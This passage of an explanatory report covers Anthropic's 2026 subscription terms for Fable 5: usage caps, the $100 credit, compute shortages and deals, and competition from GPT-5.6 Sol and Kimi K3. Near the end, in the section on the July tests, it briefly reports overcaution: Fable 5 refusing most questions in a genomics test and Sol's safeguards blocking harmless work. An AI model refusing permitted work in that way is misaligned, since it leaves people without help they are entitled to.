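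*Two Meters*, by the blogger paddo (2026), has the best measurements. It prices 8,002 turns of Fable 5 work in Claude Code at API rates. The average turn cost 42 cents, of which 67 percent went to re-reading stored text, about 20 percent to storing it, and only 12 percent to the model's output. These are one person's logs, without a matching set for Opus 4.8, but they fit Anthropic's explanation that every new message sends the whole conversation again. A subscriber who starts a fresh session for each task may therefore get far more out of 50 units than one who keeps a single conversation open all day. The size of the difference is uncertain because Anthropic has not disclosed how the subscription meter weights re-read text.

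The size of W is just as uncertain. Anthropic shows subscribers what percentage of their allowance they have used, but it doesn't publish the allowance in tokens for any plan. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) reproduces the last public estimates, which Anthropic gave in hours when it introduced weekly limits in 2025. The $100 Max tier allowed 140 to 280 hours a week of Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 hours of Opus 4. The $200 tier allowed 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 and 24 to 40 hours of Opus 4.

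Those estimates are useful for comparing the two tiers, though they are too old to predict hours on Fable 5. In July 2026, the $200 tier allowed four times as much use in a five-hour session as the $100 tier. (Anthropic removed the $200 tier's five-hour limit on November 1, according to ccclub.dev.) In 2025, however, its weekly allowance was only about 1.7 times as large for Sonnet and at most 1.6 times as large for Opus. If Anthropic kept anything like those proportions, the $200 tier in July 2026 allowed less than twice as much weekly Fable use for twice the price.

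### The effect of the five-hour limit

Fable 5 also uses up the shared five-hour allowance faster, so a subscriber with that limit can lose access for the afternoon while most of the week's Fable share is unused.

What the subscriber can do next depends on which limit stopped the work:

| Limit reached | Can the subscriber continue on another Claude model? | When the allowance returns |
|---|---|---|
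| Fable cap | Yes, if some weekly allowance is left | At the weekly reset |
| Five-hour limit | No | Five hours after the window began |
| Weekly limit | No | At the weekly reset |

Usage credits let subscribers continue past any of the three limits. Waiting five hours helps only with the five-hour limit, and a burst of heavy work can use up the rest of the weekly allowance before the current window ends.

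If the five-hour limit in this example is 10 units, one window has room for five Fable jobs or ten Opus jobs, and a subscriber needs five full windows to use the 50-unit Fable share. The 10 is only an illustration, because Anthropic doesn't publish the real proportion. Each window must end before the next can start, so the fifth can't begin until 20 hours after the first. A subscriber who still has the whole Fable share ten hours before the weekly reset has time for only two full windows, or ten Fable jobs instead of 25. The five-hour limit matters most to people who save their difficult work for one long day.

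The five-hour limit was already looser than usual in July. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* had announced a permanent doubling of the limit in Claude Code, which Vonk dates to May 6. Cowork had a temporary doubling from June 5 to August 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork June-August 2026 usage promotion*. Both changes let people use Fable 5 more intensively in one sitting, but neither raised the weekly limit, so people could reach it earlier in the week.

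### Two misreadings of "50 percent"

Anthropic said in a July 17 post on X, quoted by Willison, that Max and Team Premium would include Fable 5 "at 50% of limits". The post did not specify whose limits it meant or over what period. Anthropic's July 12 announcement, which Willison (2026) also reproduced, had been clearer, telling subscribers they could use "up to half of your weekly usage limit" on the model.

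Anthropic says on its help page that Fable use and all other use count toward the same weekly limit, which nobody can exceed without paying extra. Some readers mistakenly thought the 50 percent was extra Fable use on top of the normal weekly limit, which would give a subscriber 150 units in the example.

Android Authority made a different mistake when it reported that subscribers would get about half of "the model's normal usage limits". This wrongly implies that Fable 5 has its own allowance, which Anthropic had halved. Half is the right amount if "normal" means the terms of early June, when Anthropic had announced no separate cap. But a reader who took "normal" to mean the July promotion would halve the share again and expect 25 units instead of 50.

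### Whether the limits fell on July 20

Some reports made the more serious claim that Anthropic was shrinking the whole allowance on the day it made Fable 5 permanent. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reported that a bonus would end on July 20, "cutting regular limits by 33 percent", and that Fable 5 would get only half of what remained. TechNews' *Claude 高階訂閱可用 Fable 5 模型，但使用額度大幅縮水* (2026), published in Taiwan on July 19, also said in its headline that the allowance would shrink sharply.

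The 33 percent figure comes from the Claude Code promotion, which had raised the weekly limit there from 100 units to 150 in the example. Going back to 100 would cut the limit by one third, and half of the limit would fall from 75 units to 50.

The Decoder had good reason to expect this, because Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* gave July 19 as the last day and said that limits would then return to their standard levels. But Anthropic extended the promotion before it ended. The July 18 version of the help page, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), gave August 19 as the end date. So the predicted cut did not happen on July 20, and TechNews published its headline after the new date was available.

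The Decoder's claim was also too broad. The temporary bonus applied only to Claude Code, so ending it would not have changed the weekly limits in the chat apps or Cowork. In Claude Code, subscribers would only have returned to the standard limit, though that would still have been a loss for a programmer who had planned around the higher limit for two months.

It is unclear from Anthropic's help pages whether the Fable cap in Claude Code was half of the standard limit or half of the limit as raised by the bonus. The Decoder assumed the raised limit, which is the natural reading of "half of your weekly usage limit". If that is correct and k = 2, a subscriber working only in Claude Code could run 37 Fable jobs a week that summer instead of 25.

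### What became of the Claude Code bonus

Anthropic went on extending the bonus, which eventually lasted four months.

| Date of the announcement or help page | Bonus to run through |
|---|---|
| May 13 | July 13 |
| July 12 | July 19 |
| July 18 | August 19 |
| August 18 | August 31 |
| August 29 | September 13 |

With the August 18 extension, Anthropic said for the first time that it hoped to make the increase permanent, but warned that capacity might be tight in the following weeks. Vonk pointed out that a company has to honour a permanent increase even on its busiest day, but can choose when a promotion ends.

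On August 29, Anthropic decided to keep half of the bonus. It would permanently raise the standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25 percent from September 14 on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. Reece (2026), who copied the announcement onto a personal blog, concluded after a few readings that it was "actually bad news". A limit of 150 units with the bonus would fall by 17 percent, to 125. If the Fable cap stayed at half the limit, the weekly Fable share in Claude Code would shrink from 75 units to 62.5, or from 37 jobs to 31.

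Anthropic stated the 17 percent figure itself, but people disagreed about how openly. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* objected that the company had hidden the admission in a reply, and X users attached a correction to the main post. Commenters on the forum Hacker News called the announcement a lie. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) argues that this goes too far. It found that both figures had appeared in the same thread at the same minute and that, contrary to some reports, Anthropic had not deleted the original post. In paddo's view, the bigger mistake was to keep extending a temporary bonus until customers thought of it as their normal limit.

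Both figures are correct, as Paddo says, and which one matters depends on when a person subscribed. Someone who had been on Max since before May 13 ended up with 25 percent more weekly use in Claude Code than they had originally paid for. Someone who bought the plan on July 20, when Fable 5 became a lasting part of it, started at the higher level and lost a sixth of that weekly use eight weeks later at the same price.

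## The $100 credit and pay-as-you-go use on Pro and Team Standard

When Fable 5 moved to usage credits on Pro and Team Standard, Anthropic offered existing subscribers $100 of credits to start with. That was five times the monthly price of Pro. At API prices, it could pay for more than a thousand short questions but as few as nine long coding sessions.

### Who could claim it

Anthropic offered the credit to anyone who held a Pro plan, or a Team plan with standard seats, at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on July 19. Monthly and annual Pro plans counted, but free trials did not. Anthropic had announced the credit two days earlier, so someone who bought Pro for $20 on July 18 apparently qualified for the $100 credit.

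A Team organisation could claim $100 for each standard seat it had bought, up to $2,500, so teams with more than 25 standard seats got less per seat. Anthropic advertises the Team plan for groups of 5 to 75 people.

| Standard seats bought | Total credit | Credit per seat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500 | $100 |
| 25 | $2,500 | $100 |
| 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| 75 | $2,500 | $33.33 |

The amounts per seat are only averages, because the money went into a single balance for the whole team. One programmer could spend most of it in a few days. Owners can set a monthly spending limit for the organisation, but not every Team organisation can set limits for individual members, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. In a team with both kinds of seat, a premium-seat member who had reached the Fable cap could apparently draw on the balance too.

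Only a Team account's administrators, its Owners and Primary Owner, could claim the credit. If none of them claimed it in time, the team did not receive it. Other members did not see the offer, so those who needed the credit might never have known about it.

### Deadlines and side effects of claiming

The credits became available gradually from July 20, and subscribers had until the end of August 2 to claim them. All of them expired at the end of September 17, so subscribers had between 46 and 60 days to spend them, depending on when they claimed.

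Subscribers claimed the credit through a prompt in Claude or a banner in the usage settings. Those without a payment method on file had to add one, but Anthropic charged them only if they later bought more credits. For accounts in other currencies, Anthropic converted the $100 when it added the credit, and later exchange-rate changes did not affect the balance.

Claiming the credit also switched on usage credits for the account. Subscribers could spend the credit on any Claude model, and Anthropic started drawing on it as soon as they reached a plan limit. A Pro subscriber who passed the five-hour limit while using Opus 4.8 would start spending credit they might have wanted to keep for Fable 5. The app displays "Now using credits" when this happens. Subscribers can prevent it by switching usage credits off, but Pro subscribers who do so also lose access to Fable 5.

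### When the credit runs out

Anthropic deducts promotional credits before purchased ones. A subscriber with no credits left sees a prompt to buy more. Anyone who has turned on auto-reload, which buys more credits automatically, could move from free credits to paid ones without noticing, because Anthropic sends no separate message when the switch happens.

A monthly spending cap limits pay-as-you-go charges. At least on Team plans, the last request can go slightly over the cap, because Anthropic checks the balance before a request and counts the tokens afterwards.

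Anthropic said that after a cancellation the balance would stay visible and that people could use it until it expired "if you're on an eligible plan". Usage credits need an active paid plan, so cancelling Pro probably made the balance unusable. It is unclear whether subscribers who moved from Pro to Max kept their remaining balance, because Max allows usage credits but was not eligible for the promotion.

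### What $100 buys at API prices

Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so $100 buys either 10 million input tokens (roughly 7.5 million words) or 2 million output tokens (roughly 1.5 million words). Real work uses both, and in programming most of the input is text the model has already read, because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code resends the whole conversation with every request.

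If a conversation grows by 5,000 tokens with each of 20 requests, it ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the requests together contain 1.05 million input tokens. With prompt caching, Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for re-reading stored text, or $1 per million tokens on Fable 5.

The table prices an illustrative coding session of about that size, with 1 million input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

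| | No caching | 900,000 input tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Input at full price | $10.00 | $1.00 |
| Cache reads | None | $0.90 |
| Output | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of the session | $11.00 | $2.90 |
| Full sessions for $100 | 9 | 34 |

Claude Code uses caching automatically, so the second column is closer to what a programmer would pay. It is a little too low, though, because storing text in the cache costs more than ordinary input. Anthropic charges $12.50 per million tokens to store text on Fable 5 for five minutes. If the session stores all 100,000 new tokens, it costs $3.15, so $100 pays for 31 sessions.

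Pauses also cost money. Claude Code caches the main conversation for an hour while subscribers are within their plan's allowance, but for only five minutes by default when they use credits, as Pro subscribers always do with Fable 5. If they take a ten-minute break near the end of the example session, their next message reprocesses all 100,000 tokens, which costs $1.25 instead of 10 cents. They can change a setting to keep the one-hour cache, at $20 per million tokens stored. That adds 75 cents to the session, less than the $1.15 lost to one late break.

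A full-time programmer would probably have used up the credit quickly. Anthropic reports that companies using Claude Code spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and that 90 percent of users stay below $30. At $13 a day, $100 lasts between seven and eight working days. These figures cover all Claude models, so someone using only Fable 5 would probably spend more. Turns in paddo's Fable 5 logs cost an average of 42 cents, and at that rate the credit pays for about 238 turns.

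Short questions are much cheaper. A question with 1,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, including the model's reasoning, costs 8.5 cents. The credit covers 1,176 of them, or almost 20 a day for 60 days. The Decoder predicted that the $100 "probably won't last long". That is right for programmers who use Fable 5 every day, but people who asked it a few short questions a day would have had money left when the credit expired.

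### Buying credits or upgrading

A Pro subscriber who wanted more Fable 5 could buy credits or move to a plan that included it. The lower Max tier costs $80 a month more than Pro. Someone who regularly spends more than that on Fable 5 is therefore better off on Max, as long as the work fits within the Fable cap. The same comparison works for the other upgrades:

| Upgrade | Extra cost per month | Uncached sessions for the same money | Cached sessions for the same money |
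|---|---|---|---|
| Pro to lower Max tier | $80 | 7 | 27 |
| Pro to upper Max tier | $180 | 16 | 62 |
| Team Standard to Premium, monthly billing | $100 | 9 | 34 |
| Team Standard to Premium, annual billing | $80 | 7 | 27 |

The sessions are the $11 and $2.90 examples above. For Pro subscribers who pay by the year, the price gap to the lower Max tier is slightly wider, about $83 a month. Verdent (2026), a software vendor that compared Claude's prices on July 17, lists annual Pro at $200.

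The free credit made it sensible for Pro subscribers to wait before upgrading to Max. Two months of Pro cost $40 and two months of the lower Max tier cost $200. With the first $100 of Fable use free, a Pro subscriber had to use $260 worth over two months, or $130 a month, before Max became cheaper. Once the credit was gone, the threshold fell to $80 a month.

Discounted bundles raise the threshold again. Anthropic sells $50 of credits for $45, $250 for $200, and $1,000 for $700. At the $250 bundle's discount, $80 buys $100 of Fable use, and at the $1,000 bundle's discount it buys about $114. The subscriber has to pay the $200 or $700 upfront, but purchased credits generally don't expire on individual plans and last 12 months on Team plans.

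The size of the weekly limit is unpublished, so it is harder to say how much Fable use a Max subscriber gets for the extra $80 a month, or about $18.50 a week. Max is the better deal for someone who uses more than $18.50 of Fable at API prices in most weeks, provided the included share covers that much. It probably does. Jha (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5 access changes from July 20* that power users can run up token costs well above their subscription fees, but this is a general remark about subscriptions, not a measurement of the lower Max tier.

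Credits suit people with an occasional large project, while Max suits those with steady work, because a Max subscriber loses any unused Fable share at the end of each week. A Max subscriber who needs $80 of Fable use in a single weekend may hit the five-hour limit or the Fable cap and have to buy credits anyway. Max also has a larger allowance for other models, so someone who often runs out of Opus 4.8 may find it worth buying even at $50 of Fable use a month.

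Teams can make this choice separately for each seat. A team of ten with two heavy Fable users can move those two to premium seats for an extra $200 a month on monthly billing. The other eight can stay on standard seats and share a small balance of credits.

### Did Pro subscribers lose Fable 5?

Anthropic said on July 17 that Pro and Team Standard users would "continue to have access to Fable via usage credits". Android Authority similarly wrote that these subscribers "aren't being left behind", while The Decoder wrote that they "effectively lose access". PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Csak a drágább Claude-csomagokban marad benne a Fable 5* ("Fable 5 stays only in the more expensive Claude plans") emphasised that Pro subscribers would have to pay separately. Willison updated his post to clarify that the $20 subscription still did not cover the model.

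Anthropic's statement was accurate. A Pro subscriber could select Fable 5 on July 20 and use it in the same apps as the day before, which free users could not do. Subscribers who claimed the credit could use the model for a while without paying extra.

But the critics were right that the monthly fee paid for no Fable use after July 19. Developers could already buy Fable tokens at the same standard prices through the API, without a subscription. For Fable 5, Pro therefore offered little more than the convenience of Claude's apps and the option to buy discounted bundles.

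How much a subscriber lost also depends on which earlier terms are used for comparison. Under the June launch plan, every subscriber would have moved to usage credits on June 23, with no free credit. Pro subscribers did better than that, getting extra weeks of included access in July and then $100. Compared with the July promotion, they were worse off once the credit ran out. A Pro subscriber whose July allowance had covered $40 of Fable use a month would then pay $60 a month for the same work instead of $20. Upgrading to Max would cost even more, so people with moderate needs had no cheap way to keep what they had in July.

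For them, the credit mostly delayed the price increase until mid-September. Anthropic later cut the token prices to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The company did not repeat the credit for later Fable models.

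## Computing capacity and the cost of serving Fable 5

In June and July, Anthropic gave computing capacity as the main reason for its changing subscriber terms. There is good evidence that the company was short of chips in 2026 and paid heavily to get more. But Anthropic has never published how much capacity Fable 5 used, so there is much less evidence that the shortage forced the particular terms it chose for the model.

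### Why a flat fee is risky with a large model

AI companies run their models on specialised chips, such as graphics processors (GPUs), which they own or rent. A model's weights have to stay in the chips' memory as long as it is in service. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many weights, or parameters, Fable 5 has. Techzine put the number at 2 to 10 trillion without naming a source. If each parameter takes up one byte and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, one copy of the model would fill 25 to 125 chips. That range is too wide for working out what an answer costs Anthropic.

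One copy of the model can answer many people at once, which keeps down the cost of each answer. But every conversation in progress takes up memory, and long conversations take up more, so a copy working on long programming jobs serves fewer people than one answering short questions. As a rough guide to the difference, a coding session of 20 requests to Fable 5 costs about 34 times as much as a short question at API prices.

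Many customers also work during the same hours. In the spring, Anthropic's peak ran from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, according to Tech Brew (2026). That is morning in New York and afternoon in Western Europe. Anthropic needs enough chips for those hours, even if many of those chips are idle on a Sunday night.

Max subscribers pay nothing extra for further use within their limits, so they have little reason to give an easy question to a cheaper model. A flat fee can still work if light users subsidize heavy ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan costs $20 a month, and that serving a light user costs $5 and a heavy user $60. The plan covers its computing costs as long as no more than 27 percent of subscribers are heavy users. If a new model doubles the cost of serving everyone, that threshold falls to 9 percent, a third of what it was. A better model may also turn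 some light users into heavy ones.

Automated tools make this worse because they can use up an allowance that a person would leave half unused. In the spring, Anthropic stopped some third-party tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using its flat-rate subscriptions, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

### How caps, credits and staged access restrain use

The Fable cap limits how much each subscriber can cost. It apparently halved the maximum weekly Fable use per subscriber compared with the early June terms. It does little to discourage use below the limit, and some people may hurry to use up their share before the weekly reset. It also doesn't spread use across the day, though the five-hour limit does to some extent.

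With usage credits, subscribers have to decide whether each job is worth the money. Someone who pays $2.90 for a coding session will probably save Fable 5 for work that Opus 4.8 can't do well. Credits also bring in more revenue as use grows. But they don't cap total use, so Anthropic could still run out of chips if enough customers paid to use the model at once. It also couldn't quickly buy cheap capacity with the extra revenue. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and pays more at short notice.

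Staged access is most useful when a company doesn't know what demand will be, because it can measure use for a week or two before committing.

### Anthropic's explanation and the spring shortage

Anthropic gave largely the same reasons in July as in June, that demand was hard to predict and that access depended on capacity. The Decoder reported that when Anthropic announced the July 20 rules, it acknowledged that demand for Fable 5 had been hard to manage and that this had frustrated users. Android Authority described Anthropic as gradually expanding availability whenever more capacity came online. That description overstates what happened in July, when the extensions only prolonged existing terms and Pro and Team Standard then lost included access.

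The shortage was real, and it began before Fable 5. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion by early May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. Computing capacity is usually booked 12 to 18 months ahead, so Anthropic would have booked its July 2026 capacity between January and July 2025. Its quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Ordering enough chips for that growth would have taken remarkable foresight and a great deal of money.

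Anthropic had also been cautious about buying computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Dario Amodei saw "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. The shortage therefore resulted partly from a policy that protected Anthropic from the risk of bankruptcy.

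Subscribers experienced the shortage of computing capacity as rationing. Anthropic made sessions use up the limits faster at peak hours, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Scientific American reported complaints across Reddit, GitHub and X. Unlike outages, these measures reduced how much people could use a service that was still running. A government order made Fable 5 unavailable from June 12 to July 1, so that absence isn't evidence of a shortage.

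### The computing deals

The largest quick addition to Anthropic's computing capacity came from SpaceX. On May 6, Anthropic announced an agreement to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. It said this would provide more than 300 megawatts, with over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, within the month and would directly improve capacity for Pro and Max subscribers. That day it ended the peak-hour reduction in Claude Code for both plans. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described a company that had been struggling to meet developers' needs.

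Anthropic listed four other deals in the same announcement. Most were far larger, but few of them could help by July.

| Partner | Size | When the capacity was due |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts | Within a month of May 6, 2026 |
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 |
| Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA | $30 billion of cloud capacity | No date given |
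| Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | No date given |

The Google and Broadcom deal dates from April, according to Deutscher. At full size it would supply about 16 times as much power as Colossus 1, but none of it before 2027. The research group Epoch AI described about $35 billion of debt for Google chips that Anthropic would lease and another $15.2 billion of loans for data centres, and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on such projects. Electricity was harder to get. The head of a cloud infrastructure company told the Wall Street Journal, as Tech Brew reported in April, that all the power available through 2026 was already "spoken for".

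SpaceX disclosed the price of its deal with Anthropic in its share-sale filing, which Willison (2026) quoted on May 20. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. On that schedule, Anthropic would have had the full capacity from about July 1, the day Fable 5 returned. This fits Anthropic's explanation for including the model again, although the company had known since May that the capacity was coming.

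Anthropic seems to have bought more computing capacity from SpaceX that summer. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) noted that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for $5.03 billion of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and that Bloomberg had identified the customer as Anthropic. Three months at the May price would have cost $3.75 billion. If Bloomberg is right, the difference of almost $1.3 billion suggests that Anthropic added a lot of capacity between July and September. It could have arrived in early July, in time for the extensions, or in September, too late to affect them.

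*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by October the SpaceX agreements were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The original terms were $1.25 billion a month, or about $45 billion over three years, so most of the total must come from later additions or changes.

### Computing costs in the November filing

On November 2, Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus for its planned stock market listing. The quarter began on July 1, the day Fable 5 returned, and ended on September 30.

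| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of revenue | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Computing costs rose by 77 percent and revenue by 47 percent. Anthropic attributed its operating loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under the company's multi-year contracts.

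The $5 billion that Deutscher described as a charge for buying hardware at a premium is the whole cost of the short-term computing, not the amount Anthropic overpaid. The filing does not include a figure for the premium. Even a fairly small premium would have mattered, because the operating loss would have disappeared if the same computing had cost about 11 percent less.

The short-term purchases made up about half of all computing costs in the quarter. Anthropic would have had little reason to make them if it had plenty of spare chips. The purchases also reduced its adjusted operating margin from 19 percent to 15 percent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges.

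The filing is weaker evidence about Fable 5. Its cost figures cover the whole company over three months, including business customers who buy through the API, while the July promotion for subscribers lasted only 19 days. Even a precise figure for July would combine the cost of Fable 5 with that of every other Claude model.

The much-reported total of $895.4 billion in future commitments is even less informative about July. Anthropic expects to pay only $69.8 billion of it in the 12 months after September, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Part of the money is for Anthropic Direct, a plan to lease dedicated data centres and replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity. Forlini dates the plan's first commitments to around September 30.

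### Chips for training and chips for customers

Anthropic also needs computing capacity to develop its next models. On July 18, Willison wondered whether the company would have to cut back on training to free enough GPUs to serve Fable 5 to subscribers.

Training and serving models compete for computing capacity because the same kinds of chip can do both. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's hardware, and has built software that assigns work to different chips across its cloud providers. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 60 days. If Anthropic uses a quarter of them to serve subscribers throughout, the run takes 80 days and the next model arrives 20 days later. If it keeps them all for training, subscribers get tighter limits on the current model.

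SpaceX had faced a similar choice in deciding whether to lease Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the lease was acceptable because SpaceX's AI division had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Anthropic had no publicly known spare data centre in July. Willison was asking a question and had no information about Anthropic's plans. The company has not said whether it moved any chips from training to serving Fable 5.

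### How well capacity explains the July 20 rules

A shortage of computing capacity explains why Anthropic wanted to limit Fable 5, but not why it treated Pro and Max differently. With monthly billing, Pro and the lower Max tier cost the same per unit of use in a five-hour session. Anthropic could have limited total use by giving everyone a smaller share, such as a quarter of the weekly limit.

Removing Pro might have saved more if it had far more subscribers, which seems likely for the cheapest plan. It also protected business customers, who, as Techzine pointed out, would be less forgiving of downtime than users of a consumer chatbot. But it also gave heavy Pro users a reason to upgrade to Max, so the split made commercial sense even without a shortage. Anthropic has not published how many people were on each plan or how much they used Fable 5 at peak hours, which an outsider would need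 to know to separate these motives.

The third-quarter purchases show that Anthropic could get more computing at short notice by paying a premium, so the limit it described as "when capacity allows" was partly a matter of price. The company had to decide whether subscribers' use of Fable 5 was worth that expense, and the answer could change if they had a good rival model to switch to.

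## Competition from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3

OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available on July 9, 2026, and included it in most paid ChatGPT plans, which gave subscribers a strong alternative to Fable 5. On July 16, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was cheaper still. Anthropic announced the July 20 rules the next day, and several observers concluded that it had little choice.

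### What OpenAI released on July 9

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the strongest, Terra is a cheaper model for everyday work, and Luna is the cheapest. Through OpenAI's API, Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Its input price is half of Fable 5's, and its output price is three fifths of Fable 5's.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), people on the ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans could use Sol in ordinary chats, in the programming tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan got Terra instead. Despite the shared name, the nearest counterpart to Claude's Pro plan is not ChatGPT Pro but the lower-ranked ChatGPT Plus, which included Sol.

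OpenAI's plans also have usage limits, but the company loosened them within days. On July 12, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, whom Willison quoted, said the company was temporarily removing the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro. Sottiaux also promised changes that would make Sol use less of each allowance, and reported 6 million active users. At that point, Max subscribers had a week of included Fable 5 left.

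### Sol and Fable 5 in the July tests

The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 60 and Sol at 59 on its Intelligence Index, with both at their highest reasoning setting. Sol cost $1.04 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), and Fable 5 cost $2.75, according to the firm's chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*. Both pages rounded Sol's cost to "one third" of Fable 5's, though it is closer to 38 percent. With the same token usage, Sol's lower token prices would reduce the cost only to between 50 and 60 percent of Fable 5's, so Sol probably also needed fewer tokens.

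Sol scored 80 points to Fable 5's 77 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which combines three programming tests. Each model ran in its own company's tool, Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, so the scores reflect the tools as much as the models. That makes the comparison useful to subscribers, who buy the two together. Artificial Analysis put Sol's cost per task about 40 percent below Fable 5's. OpenAI's launch post put it about one third below, and three weeks later OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) put it at less than half of Fable 5's. Artificial Analysis had helped OpenAI with testing before the release, but it ran these tests itself, and its figure is probably the best of the three.

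OpenAI's most striking result came from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks in 55 fields that Dawn Song's team at UC Berkeley developed. OpenAI's launch post gave Sol's score as 53.6 in the text and 52.7 in the results table, and Fable 5's as 40.5. OpenAI said Sol still led by 11.4 points at medium effort, at about a quarter of the estimated cost. Fable 5 had averaged $15.70 per task in June, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE’s Hardest Tier*, so a quarter would be about $4.

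However, Fable 5 did unusually badly on this exam. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 beat it with 46.9, even though GPT-5.5 was five points behind Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. A competitor therefore had good reason to open its launch post with this benchmark.

Other tests favoured Fable 5, including some that OpenAI published. On SWE-bench Pro, Fable 5 solved 80 percent of the programming problems and Sol solved 64.6 percent, which was also below Opus 4.8's score. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of realistic office projects, Fable 5 met 56 percent of the grading criteria and Sol met 42 percent, though Sol produced the best-looking documents of any model. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 now widely available* judged that, despite Sol's impressive efficiency, OpenAI did not yet seem able to match Fable 5. Willison thought Sol was "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model". The ranking depends heavily on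 the task, so both views are defensible.

Users who switched to Sol would still have had some harmless requests blocked. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genomics test because Fable refuses most of the questions. But OpenAI said Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models, and acknowledged that this could interfere with harmless work. Like Anthropic, it offered a weaker model for blocked requests.

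### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it on their own hardware. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight model ever released. Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" both Opus 4.8 and Sol.

The second claim was too generous to K3 in comparing it with Sol. According to the site Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on the Intelligence Index, two points below Sol and one above Opus 4.8. The comparison site Arena.AI, however, ranked K3 first. Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model handled real work.

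K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder put its cost per task at about $0.94, roughly half that of Opus 4.8. The last column of the table shows what the one-hour coding session from Anthropic's documentation (50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens) would cost at each model's API prices.

| Model | API price, input / output | Intelligence Index | Cost per index task | Cost of the coding session |
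|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | 60 | $2.75 | $1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 59 | $1.04 | $0.70 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 / $15 | 57 | $0.94 | $0.38 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | 56 | About $1.90 | $0.63 |

Fable 5's tokens cost twice as much as Opus 4.8's, but it cost only about one and a half times as much per index task, apparently because it needed fewer tokens. That supports part of Anthropic's launch argument, although Fable 5 was still more expensive overall on this mix of tasks. Sol cost less than either and scored almost as well as Fable 5.

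K3 put less immediate pressure on Claude's subscriptions than Sol did. Moonshot did not plan to release the weights until July 27, so at first other companies could not host the model or check it independently. It also cost more than the very cheap earlier Chinese models. K3 was a serious alternative from the first day for companies paying by the token, but a Max subscriber who wanted a flat monthly fee and a polished programming tool would more likely have looked at ChatGPT.

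### The argument that competition forced the change

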